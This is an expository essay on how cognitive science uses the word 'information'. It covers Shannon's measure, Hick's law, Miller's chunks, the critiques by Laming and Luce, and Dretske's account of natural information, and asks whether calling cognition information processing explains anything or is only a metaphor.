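# What "information" means in cognitive science, and whether "cognition is information processing" is an explanation or a metaphor

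## Where the thesis comes from and what it says

Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, neuroscientists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists. It took shape in the 1950s, and most people who work in it start from the idea that perceiving, remembering, reasoning and deciding are ways of processing information. On this view, the senses take in information about the surroundings, memory keeps some of it, thought combines and transforms it, and behaviour results. The information-processing thesis is the claim that cognition consists in information processing, or is at least explained by it. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, an introductory textbook, presents the thesis as common ground: "Cognitive psychologists believe that human thinking is information processing." The difficulty lies in the word "information", which cognitive scientists use in several senses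 and have never agreed to define.

### Definitions that contain the word

Even definitions of cognition use the word "information". Students of animal behaviour mostly use the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's definition, in which cognition is the set of mechanisms by which animals "acquire, process, store, and act on information from the environment". This includes perception, learning, memory and decision making. *The cognitive cell*, a 2015 paper on the behaviour of bacteria, calls this definition largely uncontroversial in comparative psychology and extends it to microbes. *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, a 2025 review of whether better cognition helps animals survive and breed, adopts it in its glossary. Other reviews word their definitions differently but still use "information". *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (2025) defines cognition as the mental processes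 with which animals gather, accumulate and use information about the external world, and *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) defines it as "adaptive information processing in the broadest sense".

Some researchers object to definitions this wide. *What is cognition?* (Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) collects eleven researchers' answers to the question. The primatologist Richard Byrne defined cognition in terms of information, much as Shettleworth does, and added that it makes no difference whether the processes are conscious. The bee researcher Lars Chittka objected that such definitions let people credit plants and ant colonies with something like thinking, when the evidence shows only "some form of information processing". Barbara Webb, who works on insects and robots, would reserve the word "cognition" for the ability to use a model of the world. Both critics want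 to narrow the term, but neither denies that the animals they study process information, and Chittka takes for granted that plants do too.

In the same collection, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes calls herself a cognition "liberal", meaning that she counts a process as cognitive if it handles information in an adaptive way and scientists can usefully model it as computation. She concedes that the liberal view is vague, and asks, "What exactly is information, computation, representation?" She replies that most cognitive scientists get along fine without knowing, because "cognition" only indicates a field of study, as "life" does for biologists. That may well be right about "cognition", but it is less reassuring about "information", because the liberal definition depends on that word. Nakajima (2024) points out in *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* that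 if "information" just means knowledge, defining cognition as the handling of information is circular, because cognition was supposed to be knowing in the first place.

### Two words from two places

The idea of computation came into the study of the mind from mathematical logic. In the late nineteenth century Gottlob Frege worked out a formal language for deduction, in which a reader can check each step by the shapes of the symbols, without considering what they mean. In the 1930s Alan Turing and other logicians precisely defined an effective procedure, an explicit step-by-step method that is sure to give the right result. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied Turing's notion to the brain. They argued that networks of nerve cells, each of which either fires or does not, carry out computations.

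The term "information" came to cognitive science from engineering. Telegraph and telephone companies needed to know how much traffic a line could carry, whatever the messages were about, and in 1948 Claude Shannon gave them a mathematical measure. The same year, Norbert Wiener published his theory of control, in which a machine or an animal corrects its course using feedback about how it is doing. *Information-theoretic philosophy of mind* treats communication, control and computation as three separate theories, each developed to meet a practical need of the time.

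Piccinini and Scarantino (2010), in *Computation vs. information processing*, blame the cyberneticians, the loose group around Wiener and McCulloch, for soon blending Shannon's theory of information with Turing's theory of computation. The cyberneticians described the brain as a computer that takes in information about its surroundings, processes it, and uses the result to control the body. At first they kept the two concepts distinct, with information as what was transmitted and computation as what did the controlling. As their view spread into psychology and neuroscience, people began to use the two words interchangeably.

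Since John Watson's manifesto of 1913, behaviourists had held that psychology should study observable behaviour, and the strictest of them refused to explain it by anything going on inside. Margaret Boden, a historian of the field, argues in *Information and Cognitive Science* that information theory made it acceptable for psychologists who doubted behaviourism to talk about abstract inner processes again, because it was a respectable science about something other than matter and energy. The ambiguity of the word "information" also helped, because Shannon's sense had nothing to do with meaning but the everyday sense does, and psychologists who borrowed the first soon began to think in terms of the second. Some, like George Miller, did try to measure information. Donald Broadbent studied how it flows through a person who can attend to only so much at once, and Jerome Bruner studied how people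 use positive and negative information to learn a concept. On Boden's account, psychologists later dropped Shannon's theory but kept the word, because the theory dealt with whether a signal reaches a receiver and they wanted to know what happens inside the receiver afterwards.

The break with behaviourism was less complete than is usually said. Palmer and Kimchi (1986), in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, point out that information-processing psychologists still settle their disputes by measuring behaviour, and that later behaviourists such as Clark Hull had already proposed unseen "stimuli" and "responses" inside the organism. The computer gave psychologists a much wider range of inner events to propose, such as encoding, storing, retrieving, comparing, branching and looping.

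### Signals, maps and machines

Palmer and Kimchi give an example that illustrates most of the terms used below. In 1775 American rebels agreed on a code in which one lantern in a church window meant that British troops were coming by land, and two meant by sea. The source is whatever the message is about, here the route of the troops. The lanterns are the signal. The receiver is the watcher on the far shore, whose next move depends on what he sees. The rebels could instead have used a red light and a blue one, or cannon shots. Any pair of signals would have worked if the watcher could tell them apart and knew the code, and in that sense these physically different events carry the same information.

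Nerve cells cannot agree on a code as people can, so Palmer and Kimchi propose that evolution and learning take the place of agreement. An interpretation of a signal persists if acting on it works.

A representation is a state that stands for something and can do so incorrectly. A road map stands for a region because its structure matches the region's, with longer lines for longer roads and the dots for towns in the right directions from one another. If it shows a bridge that collapsed last winter, it is still a map of that region, but an inaccurate one. Cognitive scientists use "representation" to mean a state inside the organism that works somewhat like this.

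Computation is the manipulation of states by rules that do not depend on what the states are physically made of. The textbook example is Turing's imaginary machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Suppose the tape contains 0110, a blank, and then 01110. At each step the machine reads a symbol, looks up in a table what to do given that symbol and its current state, and writes a symbol or moves along the tape. It halts with 0111110 on the tape. Someone who knows that a run of ones between two zeros stands for a number can see that the machine has added 2 and 3 to get 5. The table does not mention numbers, and a person could follow it with a pencil without knowing that they were doing arithmetic.

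### Five assumptions and a shopping list

Palmer and Kimchi wrote as working psychologists who felt that philosophers and computer scientists had misdescribed their approach. They reduced it to five assumptions. To illustrate these, suppose a shopper tries to recall whether eggs were on the list she left at home. Palmer and Kimchi break this kind of search into a loop that fetches the next item, computes its similarity to the target, checks whether the similarity passes a threshold, and then either answers "yes" or repeats.

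| Assumption | What it requires | In the search for eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | A mental event has three parts: input information, an operation on it, and output information | "Eggs" and the remembered list go in, a search takes place, an answer comes out |
| Recursive decomposition | Any complex event breaks down into simpler events of the same three-part kind, with an order of flow among them | The search breaks down into fetching, comparing, deciding and repeating |
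| Flow continuity | Each operation finds all the input it needs in the outputs of the operations that lead into it | Comparing needs both the fetched item and "eggs"; fetching needs a record of how far the search has got |
| Flow dynamics | No operation gives output before its input is there and some time has passed | Comparing has to wait for fetching, and every round takes time |
| Physical embodiment | States of a physical system carry the information, and changes of state carry out the operations | Some state of the brain holds "eggs", and some change in the brain does the comparing |

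The explanation depends on breaking the search into a loop of steps, none of which searches for anything by itself. The steps produce a search only when they run in the right order, so the theory can explain searching without assuming a smaller searcher inside. How far to break the steps down is a matter of taste. Some theorists stop at a set of elementary operations chosen in advance, others stop at known parts of the brain, such as neurons, and many do not worry about where to stop.

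Checking for flow continuity catches errors. Palmer and Kimchi's own loop, as printed, has no instruction for what to do if the list runs out before a match is found. A programmer would quickly notice this gap, but it can go unnoticed for years in a theory written in words. This is one reason Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wanted psychologists to write their theories as running programs.

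Flow dynamics gives experimenters something to measure, because operations that take time affect how fast people respond. If the shopper goes through her list one item at a time, a longer list should take longer. But as Palmer and Kimchi admit, a theorist can often build a model that compares all the items at once and predicts the same response times. Timing can therefore rule out a particular detailed model much more easily than it can settle whether the mind works serially or in parallel.

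Palmer and Kimchi do not define information. They count "information" and "operations" among the "least understood and most problematic aspects" of the approach, and they call the situation embarrassing. They argue that Shannon's measure is unsuitable because it gives the amount of information, while psychologists mean the information itself, which is something close to the content of the message.

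This gap is bigger than it may look. A car factory takes in parts, works on them and turns out cars. Its work is divided into stations, each of which takes time and needs what earlier stations supply. If the thesis is to cover minds but not car factories, "information" must be defined in a way that excludes the factories. The lantern example helps a little, because a cannon shot could carry the same message as a lantern, whereas a door can't replace a windscreen. But indifference to the material is also a distinguishing feature of computation, and it leaves open whether anything in the system is *about* anything.

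### Why computation is a different claim

The textbook that states the thesis defines information processing as "rule-governed symbol manipulation", which is close to a definition of computation. Many scientists talk this way. Piccinini and Scarantino think this is a mistake, and they argue this by distinguishing two notions of computation. Digital computation, the kind Turing's mathematics describes, is the processing of strings of digits according to general rules, where a digit is any state the system can reliably distinguish from others. Generic computation is much broader and includes any process whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to rules, where the vehicles could be made of any suitable material.

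Digital computation does not require information about the world. A computer will multiply whatever numbers a user types in, even if they correspond to nothing outside the machine, and it will shuffle a nonsense string such as "2#r %h@" as readily as the word "avocado". A system can also process information without computing digitally. It may carry the information in a quantity that varies smoothly, or it may, for example, convert digits into a continuous signal, which is not a computation on strings.

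Computation and information processing often go together. A car's computer adjusts fuel injection using digits that correlate with the state of the engine. Piccinini and Scarantino observe that this correlation explains the computer's success, because the same computation on digits unconnected to the engine would be just as good a computation but would ruin the car.

Generic computation can occur without information processing, but all information processing counts as generic computation, because they define the term broadly enough to include it. They acknowledge that this makes it trivial to say that cognition involves generic computation. The interesting claim, that the brain computes in Turing's sense, does not follow from the fact that it processes information. Palmer and Kimchi had reached a similar result by a different argument. If the mind as a whole computes a function in Turing's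 sense, then it must be possible to break its work down into simple steps. But a breakdown could also succeed if it left one component that no algorithm can imitate, so an information-processing psychologist commits herself to less than a computationalist does.

One half of the separation, the claim that a system can compute without processing information, is open to dispute. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that there is "no computation without representation", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, several philosophers now identify at least some computational states partly by what they represent. If this is true of all computational states, then whatever computes also processes information, in the sense of states with meaning. Piccinini and Scarantino reply that computer scientists and logicians define computation without mentioning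 meaning, which seems plainly true of Turing's machine. The other half, that a system may process information without being a digital computer, does not depend on how this dispute is settled.

This confusion weakens some arguments about cognition. Piccinini and Scarantino cite arguments that cognition cannot be computation because it involves no representations. Even if cognition involves none, the conclusion follows only if computation requires representations, which is the point in dispute.

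### "I have a toothache"

"Information" needs sorting out as well, and Piccinini and Scarantino do it with a single sentence. Somebody says, "I have a toothache."

- The utterance carries Shannon information if one can treat the string of letters as the output of a process that picks letters with certain probabilities. Toothache does not come into it. A string of gibberish could carry more, if it were less expected.
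- It carries natural information about a toothache if there is a lawful connection between saying it and having one, like the connection between smoke and fire. In this sense the information cannot be false: without the toothache, the utterance does not carry it.
- It carries non-natural information because the words mean something in English. They mean it just as well when a schoolboy with perfect teeth says them on the morning of an exam.

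"The brain processes information" can be a claim about probabilities, about reliable connections between brain and world, or about states with meanings that may be false. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) notes that information processing is the most popular way to explain what it means to say that the mind computes, but finds it "too generic" unless someone explains what information is. Palmer and Kimchi had admitted much the same about their own approach forty years earlier.

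Palmer and Kimchi did not think it fatal that a psychological theory refers to entities no one has seen. Biologists such as Mendel proposed hereditary units because of regularities among offspring, long before anyone had observed DNA. Palmer and Kimchi asked of an unseen entity in psychology what biologists asked of the gene, that it describe existing results economically and lead to new predictions that experiments then confirm. By that standard they rated theories of colour vision highly and theories of language understanding poorly, since the latter tended to break down when someone made a small change to the procedure. But these ratings apply to particular theories, with particular boxes and arrows. The thesis is more general, and a theory of colour vision might succeed whether or not "information" is the right word for what passes along its arrows. This leaves open what a statement like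 "cognition is information processing" must do to count as an explanation rather than a figure of speech.

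## Shannon's measure and its use in psychology

Of the three kinds of information that "I have a toothache" can carry, only Shannon information came to psychologists with a formula. They could measure it, plot it against people's behavior, and sometimes find that they had been wrong. Many tried this during the 1950s, and the early results were striking enough that the information-processing thesis briefly looked like a quantitative law.

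Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one place a message selected at another. He granted that messages often have meaning, but considered this "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer needs to know which messages the sender could have selected, because the line has to work for all of them. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, gives an extreme example in which a sender has only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single switch can send either, closed for the Bible and open for "Yes". If the sender is equally free to pick either, the choice conveys one bit of information.

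### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The surprisal of an event is a measure of how unlikely it was:

surprisal of x = log₂ (1 / p(x))

If the watcher in the lantern code thinks there is a probability of seven in eight that the troops will come by land, one lantern has a surprisal of log₂ (8/7), or about 0.19 bits, and two lanterns have a surprisal of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of independent events multiply, while amounts of information should add. Any particular result of two fair coin tosses has a probability of one quarter, so its surprisal is 2 bits, one for each toss.

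Entropy is the average surprisal of a source, with each possible signal weighted by how often it occurs:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1 / p(x))

For the lanterns this comes to 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 3, or about 0.54 bits. It would be 1 bit, the maximum for two alternatives, if both routes were equally likely, and zero if the watcher already knew the route.

Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. H should change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly. It should be higher when there are more equally likely alternatives. And splitting a choice into stages should not change the total. For example, three options with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.46 bits. One could instead choose first between the most likely option and the other two (1 bit) and then, half the time, between those two at odds of two to one (0.92 bits). The total is 1 bit plus half of 0.92,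 which is again 1.46. Shannon proved that no other formula meets all three requirements, apart from a choice of unit. But he put little weight on the proof and thought the real justification was what engineers could do with the quantity.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes, on average, from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Suppose both routes are equally likely, so the watcher starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and fog makes him misread the lanterns one night in ten. After looking, he still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average, so the mutual information between the lanterns and his reading of them is 0.53 bits. An error rate of 10% removes almost half of the information because he cannot tell on which nights he has misread the lanterns.

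Suppose the watcher misreads the lanterns every night, taking one for two and two for one. The mutual information returns to one bit, the same as for a perfect watcher, because anyone who knew his reading could work out what the lanterns had shown. But he would send every company of militia to the wrong place. Mutual information measures how closely two variables are related, whether or not the pairing is correct.

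### Why nonsense can carry more than a word

Shannon illustrated the statistics of English by generating text in stages. In the first stage, each of 27 symbols (26 letters and a space) was equally likely at every position, which produced strings like "XFOML". Each symbol from such a source carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, so a particular string of five carries nearly 24. If a source instead picks with equal chances from a list of 1,000 English words, each word, such as "chair", carries about 10 bits. The gibberish has more than twice the Shannon information of the word because many more strings could have occurred in its place.

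Ordinary English is somewhere in between. Shannon estimated that English is roughly 50% redundant over stretches of up to about eight letters, meaning that the structure of the language determines about half of what a writer puts down. One of his methods was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If a reader can do this when half the letters are missing, at least half of the passage is redundant.

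Gibberish is still uninformative in the everyday sense, and the 24-bit figure for "XFOML" depends on what else could have been sent. If a sender had agreed to toss a coin and transmit either "XFOML" or "chair", each would carry exactly one bit. As Weaver explains, information in this sense has more to do with what the sender could say than with what the sender does say. So to say how many bits a person has taken in, one has to list what else might have happened and how likely each alternative was. An experimenter can fix this list in advance, but outside the laboratory it is often unclear what belongs on it or who should decide.

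### Ten lamps and ten keys

The experiment that did most to sell the measure to psychologists was the work of the British psychologist W. E. Hick, published in 1952. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?*, describe it in a review written for designers of computer interfaces. Hick arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and rested each finger on a Morse key that belonged to one of them. Every five seconds a device lit a lamp at random, and he had to press the matching key. In the first experiment he was his own and only subject. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, then varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten and threw out his mistakes. His reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps plus one. (The extra one allows for a further possibility that he had to keep in mind, that no lamp had lit.)

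In another experiment, Hick and a second subject made errors on purpose. Hick calculated the information they had transmitted from lamp to key, which is the mutual information between the two, and found that reaction time also followed this quantity. He concluded that people extract information at a constant rate. The slope was around 200 milliseconds per bit, so each doubling of the number of lamps added about that much to the reaction time.

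Julius Merkel showed in the nineteenth century that people react more slowly when there are more alternatives. Liu and colleagues remark that one could almost describe Hick's result as Merkel's data on a logarithmic scale. But Hick's interpretation led to predictions that Merkel had no reason to make. If reaction time depends on information, anything that changes the entropy should change the reaction time, even when the number of lamps stays the same.

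Ray Hyman tested this in 1953, using lights to which people responded by speaking. He varied the entropy in three ways: by changing the number of lights, by making some lights more frequent than others, and by introducing rules of succession, so that one light made another more likely or even certain to come next. Suppose that there are eight lights, and that one of them comes on half the time while the other seven share the remaining half equally. The entropy is 2.4 bits instead of 3, about the same as for five equally likely lights. Average reaction time should therefore fall to about what it would be with five, although there are still eight lights and eight responses. Over a range of up to about 3 bits, Hyman found that a straight line fitted all three kinds of variation:

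reaction time = a + b × H

The constant a is the time a person needs for whatever they must do regardless of the alternatives, such as seeing the light and starting to speak, and b is the time each bit adds. This is close to what Palmer and Kimchi would ask of an unseen quantity in psychology, because a single number linked manipulations that had nothing physical in common, through a prediction that could have failed.

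Even in experiments much like these, the line holds fairly consistently only up to 3 or 4 bits, according to Liu and colleagues. Beyond that, people usually react faster than the formula predicts, and they also do so for very rare signals. For reading words aloud, however, one experimenter found a straight line up to about 10 bits. The original designs also had a confound, because every extra lamp added an extra response. When experimenters later separated the two, using visual signals that people answered by voice, most of the effect came from uncertainty about the response. Much of the extra time therefore goes on choosing what to do, and less on taking in what happened.

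### Bits and chunks

In 1956 George Miller compared two limits on human performance that looked alike but had to be measured in different units. One appears in absolute judgement, where a person hears a single tone and has to identify it from a known set. Listeners made no mistakes with two or three tones, a few with four, and many with five or more. As the set grew to fourteen tones, the mutual information between tone and answer rose to about 2.5 bits, the amount that perfect identification of about six tones would give, and then levelled off.

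Surprisingly, spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitches barely changed this limit. A listener who could tell five high tones apart, and separately five low ones, could not tell all ten apart when they were mixed together. Limits for other judgements were similar, at about 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Miller concluded that people have a small and fairly constant capacity for judgements along a single dimension, and that bits were a sensible way to express it.

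The other limit was the span of immediate memory, the number of items that a person can repeat back after hearing them once. This span varies much less when measured in items than in bits, although Miller first supposed that it, too, would be a fixed number of bits. People can recall about seven decimal digits, which at 3.3 bits each make 23 bits. If 23 bits were the limit, they could recall only two or three words from a list of 1,000, at 10 bits per word, but more than twenty binary digits, at 1 bit each. They recalled about five words, or about 50 bits, and about nine binary digits, or 9 bits. Miller called the items held in immediate memory chunks.

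His next use of the idea weakens the case for the bit more than the figures themselves do. A person can learn to hear binary digits in groups of three and rename each group, so that 000 becomes 0, 001 becomes 1, and so on up to 111, which becomes 7. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith, who could remember twelve digits from 0 to 7, practised this method until he could repeat about 36 binary digits, and about 40 with larger groups. The renaming does not alter the Shannon information, because three binary digits carry 3 bits and so does one digit from 0 to 7. Smith had changed how he organised the material, which Shannon's measure does not capture.

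Miller admitted that it is also hard to say what counts as a chunk. Five short words are also about fifteen speech sounds, and nothing in the list shows which of these the listener is counting. Predicting the span requires knowing what the listener has already learned to treat as a unit, a fact about the receiver that psychologists had to find out by experiment in each case.

### When the line goes flat

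Hick's line has a similar problem. Its slope depends heavily on how naturally the response goes with the signal, which psychologists call stimulus-response compatibility. In an experiment by J. A. Leonard, people rested their fingers on small vibrators and pressed whichever one buzzed. In another, by G. H. Mowbray, they read numerals aloud. Liu and colleagues report that in both cases adding alternatives had virtually no effect on reaction time. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection*, note that people also take just as long to begin an eye movement to a target when they know in advance where to look as when they have to choose.

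Practice can have much the same effect on unnatural pairings. In a study by Knight and Dagnall, two months of practice reduced the slope from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit. After six months at a key-pressing task, Mowbray's subject responded as fast with ten alternatives as with two, though a later reviewer had some doubts about this result. Robert Seibel compared a task with 31 alternatives to one with 1,023, a difference of 5 bits. After more than 75,000 trials, reaction times for the two tasks were almost the same.

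Hick's account can accommodate a slope that falls from 73 to 23 if practice increases the capacity of the channel, so that the person now handles about three times as many bits per second. This defence is much less convincing when the slope is close to zero. If 5 more bits take no more time, the calculated rate is close to infinite, and a capacity with no limit explains nothing about delay. The simpler reading is that something other than the number of bits determines how long people take in these tasks. Ten equally likely signals have an entropy of 3.3 bits whether they are lamps in an irregular circle or buzzes under the fingertips, but the connection between each signal and its response differs between the two tasks, and the time differs with it.

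### Shannon's warning and the critics

Some of the people who understood the mathematics best had been uneasy from early on. In 1955 the chairman of a professional group of information theorists asked his colleagues whether they should extend their interests to biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon answered with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon", most of which appears in *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of him. He wrote that information theory was enjoying a "somewhat artificial prosperity", and that it might collapse once people realised that a few exciting words do not solve every problem. He said that its main results point in a very specific direction, one not necessarily relevant to psychology. He still expected many of the concepts to prove useful to psychologists, and thought some results were already promising, but he objected that people were translating words when they should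 have been testing hypotheses.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to applying information theory indiscriminately. Sayood (2018), in *Information Theory and Cognition*, suspects that some of Cronbach's objections came from misunderstanding the theory, but considers much of the warning justified. John Pierce, who wrote an introduction to information theory in 1961, was harsher. In a passage reprinted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016), he complained that psychologists using the theory were often attaching new terms to old, vague ideas, apparently hoping that "sympathetic magic" would make the ideas clearer.

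These complaints about fashion do not show that the theory is unsound. The psychologist Donald Laming made a more specific case in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (2010). He argues that Hick's reasoning assumes that a person reacting to lamps is a communication system and that this system is working at or near its maximum capacity. Laming accepts the first assumption as obviously true but rejects the second, because the argument needed to establish it requires conditions that the experiment does not meet.

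In the lantern example, odds of seven to one give an entropy of 0.54 bits a night. Yet the rebels must send at least one signal each night, which uses a full bit. They can get close to 0.54 bits a night only by saving up their news. If they waited a hundred nights and gave shorter codes to the more common sequences, they could report the whole period with about 55 signals on average, but the report would come too late to warn anyone of the troops' arrival. Shannon's theorem connects entropy to the capacity that a source needs when the sender can encode long runs of messages together. Hick could not do this because he had to press a key for each lamp before the next one lit. The theorem therefore does not explain why a single reaction should take a time proportional to entropy, even if it often does.

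Laming lists other assumptions that come with the measure. The receiver must know the probabilities of the source, and every error must matter equally. People rarely meet the second condition, as Laming's own figures illustrate. They cover 1,720 judgements of ten tones, spaced two decibels apart from 68 to 86 decibels. About 52% of the answers were right. Of the mistakes, about 85% were one step away from the right answer, and none was more than three steps away.

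If the answers were relabelled at random, so that listeners mostly called the 68-decibel tone "80" and the 70-decibel tone "72", for example, the mutual information would stay the same, because the formula depends only on how often each tone goes with each answer. But psychologists would not treat the two sets of results as equivalent. Any theory of hearing has to explain why people confuse tones that sound alike, as they do in the real results, whereas the relabelled results would show only a strange habit of naming.

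In 2003 R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had attended the early seminars on information theory at MIT, argued that the theory had faded from psychology mainly because it ignores how stimuli are related to one another. Information theory starts from a set of elements with probabilities attached. The elements have no internal structure, and any of them can be exchanged for any other without changing the result. This suits an engineer who does not care what the messages contain. The stimuli in a psychological experiment, however, are more or less similar to one another, and the similarity affects how people respond. Luce pointed out that judgements of a tone's loudness depend on the tone just before it, strongly if the two are close and hardly at all if they are far apart. Entropy cannot reflect this, because it contains no notion of distance. Luce allowed one exception, the case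 of only two stimuli, where structure largely ceases to matter. Psychologists have a successful theory of that case, in which a person decides whether a faint signal was present.

Luce's diagnosis seems stronger than the general warnings because it explains the particular failures. It accounts for the tones directly and, if read a little loosely, for chunks and compatibility too, since performance there depended on relations among the items, or between items and responses, that the probabilities did not capture.

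### The return of the mathematics

Laming saw promise in using Shannon's theory to study what information a person loses between stimulus and response. He thought its old use, as a measure of how much message passes through a person, had lost its interest and left behind words like "capacity" that are now "stripped of their meaning". The new use relies on the fact that processing data cannot add information about what produced the data. One can therefore compare how well a stimulus could in principle be distinguished with how well the person's answers distinguish it, and the difference shows how much information was lost. One can often work out what kind of information was lost, and so rule out some mechanisms, without a model of the nerve cells.

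Much recent work has this more modest character. Sayood describes a burst of activity in the 1950s, a backlash that stopped most of it, and a revival over the last couple of decades with a firmer experimental basis. The measure fits single neurons best, because an experimenter can choose the stimulus, present it many times, record the response, and estimate all the probabilities in the formula. The results, in bits per second, vary widely depending on how one thinks the cell encodes its signal. Butts and Goldman, whose work Sayood summarises, used a measure based on mutual information and found that when there is little noise, a cell is often most useful for telling stimuli apart where its firing rises or falls steeply, rather than near the stimulus that makes it fire most, as one might expect. A small change in the stimulus affects the firing a lot on these slopes but hardly at all near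 the peak.

The efficient coding hypothesis goes further and proposes that evolution has shaped sensory systems to carry as much information about their usual surroundings as they can, given limits such as noise and energy. Toby Berger and William Levy applied this reasoning to an idealised cortical neuron. They asked which distribution of intervals between spikes would give the most bits per unit of energy, and derived a specific distribution with a minimum interval while the cell recovers. The hypothesis also addresses the need, noted above, for a list of alternatives with probabilities. At least in principle, the probabilities now come from the animal's normal surroundings rather than from an experimenter's list.

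Sayood also counts reaction times among the strong reasons for applying the theory to cognition, since they rise with the surprisal of a single event and with the entropy of a set. This seems to overrate the evidence, given Leonard's results with vibrators and Seibel's with a thousand alternatives. The relation is real over a certain range of tasks, but practice can almost abolish it, so it is hard to treat as a basic fact about minds.

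The most direct answer to Luce comes from a part of information theory called rate-distortion theory. Shannon had already mentioned, as one aim of his 1948 paper, the savings that the "final destination of the information" makes possible. A telephone line need not reproduce differences that no listener will notice. In rate-distortion theory, one first states how bad each possible error is, by giving a cost d(x, y) for answering y when the truth is x. The theory then gives the fewest bits with which any system could keep the average cost down to a chosen level D:

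R(D) = the smallest I(X;Y) for which the average of d(x, y) is at most D

Suppose there are nine equally likely tones. Naming each one exactly takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If errors of one step are acceptable but larger ones are not, the listener can sort the tones into three groups of three adjacent tones and always answer with the middle tone of the group. This takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is exactly half. The same 1.58 bits would be useless if the answers were scrambled, so similarity matters here in the way Luce said it could not in the original theory.

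Capacity-limited models of perception and memory apply this idea to people. The modeller assumes that a person has a limited number of bits and uses them to keep serious errors rare. One advantage over the work of the 1950s is that these models predict the pattern of errors as well as their number. They also predict that the pattern should shift when some errors become more serious, even if capacity stays the same.

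Shannon's theory does not supply the cost function, however. Researchers have to find out which errors matter to the person or animal, and if they can choose the costs freely after seeing the data, a good fit is weak evidence for the model. The models are convincing to the extent that independent evidence supports the costs, such as what the animal eats or what the experimenter pays for. As with chunks, the calculation depends on a fact about the receiver, and much of the psychology is in that fact.

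### If "information" means Shannon information

On this reading, "cognition is information processing" means that states inside an organism vary with its surroundings, that behaviour varies with those states, and that both dependencies can be measured in bits. This is surely true, and it is not a metaphor, because the mutual information between Hick's lamps and his key presses is a literal quantity, just as the correlation between height and weight is.

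Shannon's measure also applies to many things that are not minds. In the car factory described earlier, knowing how many doors were delivered in a week reduces one's uncertainty about how many cars leave. Any two correlated things have mutual information, so a definition of cognition that relied on Shannon information alone would have to include the factory, tree rings and tides. Picking out minds requires a further condition that Shannon's measure does not supply.

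The thesis also fails as a general explanation. The hypothesis that people take longer because there are more bits was a good one and predicted Hyman's results, but it failed for well-practised tasks and natural responses. The corresponding claim about memory failed for nearly everything that people had to remember. Shannon's mathematics still has a narrower use, because it sets limits on what any mechanism can do with the signals it gets and helps researchers find where a particular system loses information. A psychologist can use it in this way without believing that cognition consists in processing bits.

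The measure also leaves out what a signal means. Sayood observes that information theory is about whole collections of messages, whereas cognition is usually about a particular one. The watcher who sees two lanterns in the church window learns that the troops are coming by sea. The surprisal of that single signal is 3 bits on the odds assumed above, but it would be the same for any other news he had thought equally unlikely. The philosopher Fred Dretske later tried to explain what a signal indicates using some of Shannon's ideas about probability, but he had to add a link between the signal and a particular fact.

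## Information as a link between signal and world

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske set out to supply the content that Shannon's measure leaves out. He points out that one can average the amounts of information two messages carry, but not their contents. For example, there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married.

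### A raw material for minds

Dretske thought of information as "the raw material out of which minds were manufactured". It was a relation that existed before there were any minds, and he wanted to build knowledge, belief and meaning from it. He rejected the view, held by many cognitive scientists, that minds create information by interpreting events that have no meaning of their own, because an explanation of how some physical systems come to interpret things cannot start with interpreters.

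Natural information links a signal to the world, as smoke is linked to fire, and the link has to be more than a coincidence. Dretske's phone rings because someone has dialled his number, so the ring carries the information that someone is calling him. It carries no information about a neighbour's phone, even if that phone is ringing too. Similarly, a barometer carries information about the weather because its reading depends on atmospheric conditions, but tea leaves that happen to match a person's future carry no information about it.

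His definition turns this dependence into a probability:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is whatever the signal is about, F is a property s might have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Dretske illustrates k with chess. Suppose a player learns from a signal that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the knight must be on either that square or one other, the signal carries the information that the knight is on the other square. For someone who does not know this, the same signal only rules out one square.

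### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gave three reasons for insisting on certainty. The first is that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information separately but not together. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a signal might give a probability of 0.91 that a bird is a duck and 0.91 that it is female, but less than 0.9 that it is both.

The second reason is that Dretske accepted what he called the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A photocopy of a photocopy still has the original text on it. The principle holds if each link gives certainty. If each link gives a probability of only 0.91, the probability at the end of the chain may drop below a threshold of 0.9, and the information is then lost even though every link met the threshold. This matters for the information-processing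 thesis because perception is a long chain from an object to light, to the eye, and then through successive brain areas.

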